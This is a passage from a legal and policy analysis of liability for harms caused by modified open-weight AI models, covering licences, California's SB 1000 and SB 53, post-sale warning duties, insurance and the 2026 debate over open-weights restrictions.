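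Suppose B relabels its copy of A's model as Apache 2.0 and D downloads it. B cannot grant rights that A never gave it, so the new label doesn't cancel A's restrictions. But D agreed at most to the terms B displayed, and A would struggle to enforce a ban or an indemnity that D never saw. In C's case, D stole the copy and agreed to nothing. Copyright binds people without their agreement, but it is doubtful that copyright protects model weights, because an algorithm produces them.

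A developer's terms are more likely to protect it if people must identify themselves and accept the terms before they download the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends this kind of gated access, or a separate contract, to anyone who needs others to comply. It found that in 91,067 of 232,270 chains, a component with an unknown licence was followed further down the chain by a definite licence label. Gated access gives the developer a record of the people who download the model directly, but not of those who later copy it from them.

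The operator would also benefit if modifiers followed the terms more often. Meta requires the names of some models built with Llama to begin with "Llama", and every distributed copy to carry a notice naming Meta as the copyright holder. If A had similar rules and C had obeyed them, the police could connect the copy on D's computer to A within minutes, and A's own rules would have helped the operator prove causation.

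### Laws that void waivers and indemnities

A legislature that wants developers to bear liability has to stop them from contracting out of it. SB 1047 would have voided terms that waived a developer's liability under the bill, or shifted it to other people in exchange for access to the developer's products. The AI LEAD Act would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit liability under the Act.

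The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm has the same aim. Its findings state that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with little ability to test the models. The bill's remedies would override any contrary contract term, including limits on liability, compulsory arbitration and clauses that fix which court hears a dispute. A's licence cannot bind the grid operator, so the override would mainly help victims who had accepted A's terms, such as a hospital that ran the model itself.

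The bill's ban on indemnities would affect A more, but it has gaps. It protects only people who are not frontier developers, so if C met the bill's definition of one, its promise to indemnify A would stand. The ban also covers only liability under the bill, so A could still invoke the indemnity if the operator won an ordinary negligence suit instead. And the bill makes the promise unenforceable "in any court of this State", which might encourage A to add a clause to its licence choosing another state's courts. The bill overrides such clauses for claims under the bill, but A's claim against C would be for breach of contract.

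### SB 1000: making licensors police their licensees

California has also tried to use licences to make developers control modifiers. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and effective from August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to embed a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their systems create. Since a modifier could remove the labelling, the original Act required providers' contracts to make licensees keep it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) explains that a provider had to revoke the licence if it knew a licensee had removed the labelling.

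SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act, at first made this duty stricter. The March 2026 draft, analysed in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026), cut the time for revoking a licence from 96 hours to 48. The June draft allowed 72 hours and required the licence to state that the provider could end the licensee's permission. It also limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and made clear that providers did not have to monitor anyone. The trade group TechNet still complained that the bill left model developers to police their customers' compliance.

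Later that month GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They objected that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on a project without fear of losing permission. They added that the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems, and proposed that providers should only have to notify users, as in the EU's code of practice on transparency.

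The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, published a sharp reply, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026). Kühn argued that the widely used AI systems were not open source and that the conflict was largely imaginary. The MIT licence lets a distributor add its own terms. The GPL, which requires people to share their changes on the same terms, already ends automatically for anyone who violates it.

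Kühn was right that a developer could comply with the June draft and still start from an open-source licence. But adding a revocation clause removes the permanent permission that the coalition wanted to protect. Breaking a Californian labelling law also doesn't end the GPL, which ends only when somebody breaks its own terms. Developers who wanted to publish under an unaltered permissive licence therefore did face a conflict.

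The legislature largely accepted the coalition's proposal, and SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the result as a process of notice, remediation and reporting in place of revocation. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a provider must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the licence. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that the system no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end that licensee's permission or send a notice. The notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report to the provider. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General.

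Suppose A publishes an image generator under the MIT licence and B removes the labelling. While B is anonymous, A doesn't have to do anything about B's copy. If a journalist tells A who B is, A can send B the notice and, if B ignores it, report B to the state. A would owe $5,000 for each day it failed to act as required. B may also have to comply as a provider, because SB 1000 removed the condition that a system must have more than a million monthly users.

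The law concerns labels, so it wouldn't apply to D's attack on the grid, but legislators could copy its approach for other kinds of modification. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues for the underlying principle that a developer's obligations should depend on what it actually knows and controls. But this approach gives developers a reason not to find out how their models have been modified. That may be acceptable when labels are missing, but not when safeguards have been stripped from a model that can attack a power grid.

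## What a developer must do once harmful derivatives circulate

SB 1000 sets out what a developer must do when someone strips the labelling from its model. The law is much less clear about a developer's duties when a derivative is causing serious harm, although derivatives have caused such harm for years.

### Derivatives that have already done harm

The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) recounts its history. Runway ML, a New York company, released the model in October 2022. The model built on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing power, so it is debatable who the original developer was.

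Hobbyists trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on adult sexual material. In June 2023 the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and researchers at Stanford reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make images of child sexual abuse. A year later, derivatives of this kind were still the most popular tool in the offender communities Thorn studied, and some offenders had trained them further on images of real abuse.

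The original model was also part of the problem. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse (CSAM) in a public data set, part of which was used to train the Stable Diffusion models. Thorn thinks that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce such material without modification, but that more careful training would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had been careful too. The case therefore combines B's kind of modification with C's.

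The harm is well documented. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) states that in 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. It found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. Some offenders train models on pictures of known survivors, who then have to live with new images of themselves. The foundation's totals don't separate material made with derivatives from material made with other tools, but it describes open models as offenders' tool of choice. Members of some offender forums are told to avoid hosted services because a company might trace them.

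Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, more than a year after Thorn and the Stanford researchers reported the misuse. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Two campaigners had been pressing the organisations involved to act. Thorn found no sign that other hosting sites had also removed it.

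Authorities have pursued users and website operators. In 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of abuse images with Stable Diffusion. A federal appeals court agreed in August 2026 that the charge of possessing the images was unconstitutional as applied to him (Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026)), but the appeal did not concern the charges of producing and distributing them. San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of websites that generate fake nude images. No reported judgment appears to hold the original developer of an open model liable for harm done with a derivative.

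New criminal laws may apply more directly to people who modify models. When the Internet Watch Foundation wrote its report, the British Parliament was considering a bill to criminalize making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images. EU institutions were negotiating a similar ban on models designed for that purpose. A ban of that kind would not normally cover a general-purpose model just because somebody else had adapted it.

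Much less is known about language models. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research by Simonovich, who identified variants of open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This shows that such variants exist, but not how much damage they have done or whether criminals could have managed without them.

### Six possible duties

A developer that learns of a harmful derivative could do several things, none of them fully effective.

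| Duty | What A would do about B's copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Search hosting sites and public forums for dangerous derivatives | Private copies are invisible |
| Warn | Tell users and likely victims what the copy can do | A doesn't know most users, and criminals ignore warnings |
| Report | Notify a regulator | The regulator can't recall the copy either |
| Stop distributing the original | Take its own download page down | Existing copies still work |
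| Ask hosts to remove derivatives | Send the hosting site a notice | Anyone can upload the copy elsewhere |
| Fix the next version | Change the training or the form of release | People can keep using the old version |

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, recommends monitoring misuse, setting up channels for reporting incidents and having a policy for retiring models. It divides this work among original developers, modifiers, hosting services and application developers. The recommendations are voluntary, so a victim could not sue a developer merely for ignoring them.

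### The duty to warn after a sale

American product law does impose a duty on some manufacturers that learn of a danger after selling a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability makes a seller liable for failing to give a later warning if a reasonable seller would have given one. U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out its four conditions:

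- the seller is aware that the product is seriously dangerous, or ought to be
- the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk
- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

In that case, a man was badly hurt when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to ask the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron also knew which dealer owned the car. The court predicted that New Hampshire would recognise the duty, and let the plaintiffs present their evidence at trial.

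Most states now recognise some duty to warn of a product's dangers after sale, but whether the duty applies depends heavily on the facts. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), for example, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the maker of a ventilator's motor had no duty to warn the ventilator's users of a possible fire hazard.

A manufacturer's duty to warn does not necessarily end when someone else modifies its product. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, a 17-year-old shop worker, Luis Liriano, caught his hand in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the machine with a safety guard, but the guard came off while Liriano's employer had the machine. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when the modification would defeat a claim that the design was defective. The jury put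 5% of the liability on Hobart and 95% on the employer. A second trial then assigned a third of the fault to Liriano. A 5% share of the $600 million grid loss would be $30 million.

The removed guard resembles the safeguards that B stripped, but a warning would have been much more useful to Liriano than to B or D. The judges reasoned that a label could have told Liriano that guards existed and that he could ask for one, whereas B removed the safeguards deliberately and D wanted a copy without them. In a decision published by New York Courts, a New York court confirmed that the duty to warn can survive substantial modification, but also noted that some hazards require no warning.

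### Whom could A warn?

The usual reason for the duty is that a manufacturer is in a "unique and superior position" to follow how people use and adapt its products, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Recovering Under the Theory of Failure to Issue Post-Sale Warnings* (2004). This reason is weak for open-weight models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the companies behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used". A hosting site often knows more than the developer about which derivatives are popular.

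Suppose three months after A publishes its model, a security researcher shows A that criminals used B's copy in a failed attack on a power grid in another state. A now knows of a substantial risk, which satisfies the first condition. It still can't identify most people who have the copy, and the most dangerous of them would ignore a warning. If the law required A only to warn users, A would have to do little more than post a notice for honest people who downloaded B's copy without realising its safeguards were gone.

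But A can easily find out who runs power grids. It could tell the operators and their regulators which weaknesses the criminals had tried to exploit, so the operators could repair them. The warning would cost very little compared with a $600 million loss. The Restatement's conditions refer to the people "to whom a warning might be provided", which could include likely victims, although the cases in this area concern people who used the product. The operator would be asking a court to extend the duty, and it would have a good argument on these facts.

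The operator would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. *Liriano* could help here. The court held that if conduct is careless precisely because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury follows, the defendant must produce evidence that its carelessness was not a but-for cause. The developer might do so by proving that the operator had ignored similar warnings from others.

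A's connection to D's software is a weaker basis for a duty. In *Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals held that manufacturers must warn of some dangers that arise when people use their product together with another company's. That rule applies only when the manufacturer's product needs the other product to work as intended, and A's model works without D's scanning tools.

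All this assumes that the model is a product and that A distributed it commercially, and A could dispute both assumptions. Some states also recognise the duty in negligence law, which would give the operator another basis for a claim.

### Taking down the original and its derivatives

The duty to warn does not normally include a duty to recall. Under the same Restatement, a seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or regulator required the recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. Published weights cannot truly be recalled, but A can stop distributing new copies. Each download after A learns of the danger is a new act of distribution, and a court could judge it by what A knew at that time. If B had downloaded the model a month after the researcher's report, A could not defend itself by relying only on what it knew at launch.

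Child-safety groups and several technology companies have accepted a stricter standard for image models. Thorn describes a consensus that developers and hosts should remove a model that can generate child abuse images, at least until it is fixed. Thiel has also called for withdrawing "tainted models", according to Newsday. Such a rule is easier to justify for a model trained on known abuse images than for a general language model with many lawful users. Withdrawing A's model would inconvenience companies like Cursor that build on it, while D could keep using its copy.

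Which file to remove depends on which one contains the dangerous ability. In B's case the original already contains the ability to attack a grid, so removing only B's copy would still let someone else make another for $300. In C's case the derivative contains the added skill, so asking hosting sites to remove it would do more good than withdrawing A's original.

These requests can work. When Thorn told Hugging Face that a copy of the tainted training data seemed to be on the site, Hugging Face contacted the uploader and eventually disabled access. A would need to choose its targets carefully, since many models without refusals belong to people with no criminal purpose. It should also expect offenders to move to private channels. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that they already exchange models through encrypted networks and store them offline, where neither A nor a hosting site can find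 them.

### Would A have to report B's copy?

The three main state measures on incident reporting give different deadlines, but their definitions matter more than their deadlines.

| Measure | Deadline | Incident involving B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Not covered, because A did not control the copy |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Possibly covered, but only after serious harm |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Probably the same as SB 53 |

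SB 1047's definition of an incident included events that only increased the risk of a catastrophe, so the failed attack might have qualified if A had controlled B's copy.

SB 53 does not expressly exclude other people's derivatives, but the incident must concern one of the developer's own frontier models. A could argue that B's copy is no longer A's model. Even if A lost that argument, the failed attack would not count, because the relevant categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe.

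One of those categories covers an unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or bodily injury. If D's blackout killed a hospital patient, A's duty to report might therefore depend on whether A's licence banned removing safeguards, as it might under the FRONTIER Act. A licence term is a poor reason to treat two identical attacks differently. The amended RAISE Act probably has the same problem.

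None of the three rules would have required a report about Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model falls far below their computing thresholds, and sexual abuse imagery, the best-documented harm from derivatives, is not among the catastrophes they list. A better rule would require developers to report credible evidence that someone had used any derivative of their model in a serious attack, including a failed one. It need not make the developer liable for the attack.

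### What A's next release requires

The legal standard is still reasonable care once harmful derivatives circulate, but knowing about them can change what reasonable care requires. Suppose a developer is preparing a second model and could halve the chance of a $600 million attack by spending $4 million on better safeguards and a slower release. If it reasonably estimates that chance at 0.5%, the precaution avoids $1.5 million of expected harm, and the developer can skip it. If a failed attack using a derivative of its first model raises a reasonable estimate to 2%, the precaution avoids $6 million, and a developer that skips it looks careless.

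Evidence about the first model would probably be relevant in a lawsuit over the second. *Jenks* describes an earlier New Hampshire case in which the plaintiffs wanted to tell the jury about 14 other lawsuits over the same snowplow mount. The state's highest court agreed that the other lawsuits were relevant to whether the manufacturer knew of the danger, but it allowed the trial judge to exclude them because the manufacturer had admitted knowing and the details might have confused the jury.

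A developer should not have to assume that every misuse of its last model will recur with its next one. The two models may differ in ability, and the last model may have contributed little to the earlier attack. Releasing a safer model also does not stop people from misusing the older one. In 2024, the version of Stable Diffusion that offenders favoured was an older, lightly filtered one.

### Would a duty to monitor reward not looking?

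The reporting deadlines have the same weakness as SB 1000, because a developer doesn't have to report an incident it never discovers. The duty to warn is better designed because it also applies to a seller that reasonably should know of the risk.

Courts would still have to decide how hard a reasonable developer would look for harmful derivatives. Nobody could expect A to find copies on private disks or in encrypted chats, but it could maintain an address for reports, search the main hosting sites for popular derivatives of its model, and read what security researchers and child-safety groups publish. These steps would cost little compared with the $150 million A spent on training. A small university laboratory could reasonably do less.

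Someone at the developer must also act on the reports. Textron's assistant general counsel received the 2003 letter about the fatal fall and asked for details, but apparently did not tell others at the company. A statute could deal with this by treating the whole company as knowing the contents of a credible written notice from the day it arrives.

An explicit duty to monitor would reverse a developer's incentive not to look for harmful derivatives, because failing to look would itself be a breach. But monitoring would also produce evidence for plaintiffs, so a developer might search as narrowly as the law allowed. A legislature could reduce the temptation to do so by stating what a minimum search includes and providing that a prompt report or warning is not an admission that the original release was careless. The operator could still use the facts in the report to prove its case.

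## Whether liability would reduce open release and favour closed-model companies

A developer that had to look for dangerous derivatives, warn people about them and pay for the harm they did could avoid most of that burden by never publishing its weights. Bloomberg Law reported in June 2024 that opponents of SB 1047 feared companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving nothing for start-ups that can't afford to train their own. Li, whose institute at Stanford receives some of its funding from Google and IBM, worried that a few large companies would end up controlling the technology. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of criticisms from the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes an opponent who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps".

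The argument that liability would reduce open release and favour closed-model companies has several steps, each of which could fail separately. Liability for modified versions would cost open-weight developers more than closed ones, and open-weight developers could not price it, monitor it or insure against it. They would therefore stop publishing weights, start-ups and universities would lose the models they build on, and customers would move to closed-model companies.

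### The extra cost of openness

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the best case that liability would burden open developers more than closed ones. Closed developers keep control of their models, so they can adapt more easily to uncertain liability rules. They have also set most of the industry's safety customs. If a jury compares an open developer with a rival that screens every request, the open developer may look careless for lacking a filter it could not have enforced on downloaded weights.

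How much liability favours closed-model companies depends on the rule. Strict liability clearly favours them, because an open developer would pay for harm done with versions that others modified, while a company that hosts its own model has no such copies in circulation. Negligence favours them less, because their continuing control over the model and the logs they keep also expose them to lawsuits.

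### Insurance

Insurance would let A exchange a small chance of ruin for a predictable yearly premium, but insurers have been withdrawing from AI. Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, has issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One form excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to Carrier Management (2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM describes broader "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover for any claim involving the use or development of AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most insurers have decided they cannot insure AI liability for now.

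Closed developers also struggle to get enough insurance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI has obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for half the damage from D's attack. The company is considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead.

Insurers worry most about a failure in one widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral in *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not a failure like that. The models aicentral has in mind come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. D's $600 million attack is nearer to the kind of loss Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb, though a popular derivative could produce many attacks.

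Insurers may even find closed models harder to price than open ones. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers struggle to assess models outsiders cannot examine. An insurer could download A's model and test it, but would still have to guess what C might add.

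A few specialist insurance policies for AI exist. Munich Re sells performance warranties to AI developers and to businesses that use AI internally, and Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. These policies are better suited to a company that runs its own model than to one whose model strangers have modified.

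The shortage of insurance therefore hurts small developers more than open ones. Publishers of open weights include Meta and Alibaba as well as much younger companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek. Meta could cover D's damage without insurance, since it was able to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. A start-up could not cover that damage, whether it published its weights or kept them on its own servers.

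### What developers have said and done

Meta's record is a useful test because the company published its models for years, withheld one, and then resumed publishing. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company wanted to keep some parts of its new models proprietary and to check that open versions would not add new levels of risk. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, later said the model had triggered "high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology (Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*).

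In August, Meta published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for the removal of "hurdles" facing American open models (Fortune (2026)). According to WDEZ, he was referring to restrictions on training data. In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. The company said it gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met its own thresholds for release (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)). It had yet to publish the full evaluation report.

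No developer appears to have publicly named liability as its reason for withholding weights. This is only weak evidence that liability doesn't matter, because a company gains little by announcing that it fears lawsuits. A model that might help somebody make a biological weapon would also worry a company's lawyers as well as its safety staff. But the reasons Meta gave for withholding weights, danger and commercial advantage, would exist without any new liability law.

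California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and American companies have kept publishing weights. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July, Meta released its two models in August and October, and Amazon released Ergo in December. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework evidently did not stop them. However, SB 53 doesn't make anyone pay for harm done with derivatives, so these releases aren't evidence of what SB 1047 or a strict liability law would have done. They are better evidence about the effect of negligence liability, which already applied to all of these companies, though a single large verdict against a developer could change their behaviour.

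### Who depends on open weights

Many developers would be affected if open releases stopped. By August 2025 they had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. *Life After Llama* reports that developers who had built projects on Llama were concerned when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. They could still use Llama, but a start-up that stays on an old model falls behind competitors with access to newer ones.

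Some academic work is impossible without a model's weights. A hosted service lets researchers put questions to a model, but not look inside the network or freely test what an attacker could change. TamperBench could test attacks on 21 models because their developers had published the weights. Research of this kind provides much of what courts would need to know about removing safeguards. An influential 2023 brief by Stanford and Princeton researchers, summarised by ComplexDiscovery, credits open models with making independent scrutiny easier, speeding up innovation and limiting market concentration.

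A lot of this work doesn't need the largest models. The models trained for *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, far too few for a law like SB 1047 to cover. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded open text models, some were about 400 times larger than others. If liability applied only to the largest models, universities would keep many of the models they use but lose the chance to study the most capable ones, whose dangers matter most.

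Institutions in poorer countries have fewer alternatives to open models. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the specialised chips AI needs. Elsewhere, a university or ministry can download a smaller open model and adapt it on an ordinary server.

The economic loss is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that figure covers software in general, so it doesn't measure how much value would be lost if developers withheld only their most capable weights.

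### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

In July 2026, companies argued over who would profit from restrictions, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models and reports suggested that US officials might restrict Chinese ones. NVIDIA's open letter of 24 July urged the US government not to prohibit open weights. The signatories argued that open models create competition among developers and among suppliers of computing, chips and applications, and that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked into one provider.

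In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) counted 25 companies and groups that signed the open-weights letter on the first day, and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. All three mainly sell access to closed models, so they had the most to gain from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes as Anthropic's largest investor, also signed within days. More than 250 organisations eventually signed, according to Slater, but Anthropic did not.

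| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Organised the letter | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Offer other companies' open models through their cloud services |
| Meta | Signed | Competes with closed rivals by publishing weights |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Signed | Invest in start-ups, many of which need cheap models |
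| Google | Signed late | Sells closed models, but also offers open ones through its cloud |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Sells closed models, but has published gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models and has published no weights |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by the company on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones misusing them. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's assumption that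 wide access necessarily helps defenders, because in biology an attacker might use a model to make a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

Critics doubted his motives. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, added in his headline that the company just wanted to ban everything that made them good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought an industry that had been sued for training on pirated books needed to explain its complaint about distillation more fully. The Next Web found his position inconsistent with Anthropic's objection in June, when the US government restricted two of its models, that other models offered the same capability. The signatories could make the same argument about open weights, and A would make it in court about its rivals' models.

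The comparison is fair up to a point, but Anthropic could still repair or withdraw its models because it hosted them. The charge of self-interest is a reason to check Amodei's arguments, but it applies equally to most of the signatories. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models goes against Anthropic's interest, since he concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Compulsory testing, by contrast, would benefit Anthropic, because a sound test of published weights has to include copies without safeguards, and open models would therefore fail more often. That would be fair if the test measured real danger, but not if its designers merely assumed that openness was dangerous.

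Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement mentions liability. But a liability rule that made publishing models too expensive would have a similar effect to a ban, and the signatories also opposed "premature restrictions".

### Developers beyond the reach of American courts

Closed-model companies would not necessarily gain the customers that American open developers lost. Chinese open models are increasingly popular with American companies trying to cut their AI bills, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. A company that chose A's model because it was cheap, or could run on the company's own machines, might well switch to Kimi K3.

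Suing the Chinese developer would be difficult. An American court can hear a claim against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the place where the operator sues. Posting a file that anyone can download may not be enough. Even if the operator won, it could collect only from assets within the court's reach, unless a foreign court agreed to enforce the judgment. Developers that sell services in the United States are easier to sue and collect from, so in practice liability for derivatives would affect Meta and Amazon much more than Moonshot.

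The US government has other ways to pressure foreign developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a list that would have required American companies to get a licence before using their models. The Treasury Secretary has also threatened sanctions. These measures would not compensate victims, and people often ignore bans, even at work. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% said their organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

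A legislature could instead make American companies answer for the foreign models they host or sell. That would give some victims a defendant within reach and remove part of the foreign developers' advantage. It would not help if D had downloaded the weights directly.

### When fewer releases are the right result

Supporters of liability often reply that high thresholds spare small companies. Wiener said this of SB 1047, and he was right that small companies would not have had duties under the bill. But start-ups feared that the developers whose models they used would stop publishing them. AI Frontiers adds that a threshold creates a "regulatory cliff", because a developer's liability becomes uncertain as soon as its model crosses the threshold. A developer might then publish only models just below it. Open models would remain available but stay behind the best closed ones, as gpt-oss already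 did when OpenAI released it two days before GPT-5.

Another reply is that immunity makes victims subsidise open models. If A owes nothing, the grid operator bears the $600 million, and the companies that benefited from A's free model contribute nothing. As Choi argues, public benefit does not excuse a lack of care. The subsidy is also poorly targeted, because immunity is worth most to the developer whose model is most likely to cause a disaster. If the public wants more open models, a grant would at least spread the cost among taxpayers.

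AI Frontiers argues that governments should not restrict open models based on speculative forecasts. This is a stronger objection to bans than to liability. Damages are due only after harm has happened, so if the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong, A pays nothing. A would still have to make its own forecast before publishing, and a cautious company might decide not to publish.

Liability should prevent an open release that would do more expected harm than good. The problem, which Ramakrishnan raised about strict liability, is that A keeps only part of the public benefit. Suppose A can either host its model or publish the weights, and publishing would win slightly more business for A's other services. The table gives expected amounts in millions of dollars for a fairly safe model and a dangerous one. The total benefit includes A's own profit.

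| | Host | Publish the safer model | Publish the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Net gain to society | 59 | 94 | 40 |
| A's profit with immunity | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| A's profit under strict liability | 19 | 17 | −37 |
| A's profit under negligence, if courts judge correctly | 20 | 23 | −37 |

Society does best if A publishes the safer model and hosts the dangerous one. If A is immune from liability, it publishes both. Under strict liability it publishes neither, because publishing the safer model would cost it $5 million more in expected damages and earn it only $3 million more in business. The public then loses $35 million of net benefit. Under a negligence rule A publishes only the safer model, since a court would find that reasonable but would find it careless to publish the dangerous one.

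Under a negligence rule, if A published the safer model, hosting would be more profitable only if courts wrongly held A liable for more than half of the resulting harm, leaving aside legal fees. The result also depends on how much of the benefit A keeps. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open includes some commercial terms, so many developers, but not all, can use the model for free. A developer that earns more from its open model can afford more liability, but restricting free use makes the model somewhat less open.

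Strict liability would also deter large companies more than small ones. Suppose the $6 million of expected harm is a 1% chance of a $600 million attack, and A has only $50 million in assets. A can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is $0.5 million and publishing is still more profitable than hosting. The risk of bankruptcy may deter its founders more than a $0.5 million bill would. But if they consider only expected profit, strict liability would leave open release to the companies least able to compensate victims.

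Foreign models also affect whether A should publish. If D could do the same damage with a Chinese model, A would prevent little harm by hosting its dangerous model instead of releasing it. The public would also gain less from A's release, because customers could already download the Chinese model. Suppose publishing now adds only $10 million of benefit and $1 million of harm. A should publish, but under a strict liability rule that ignored the foreign model, it would still expect to pay $60 million. A court deciding negligence could take the foreign model into account.
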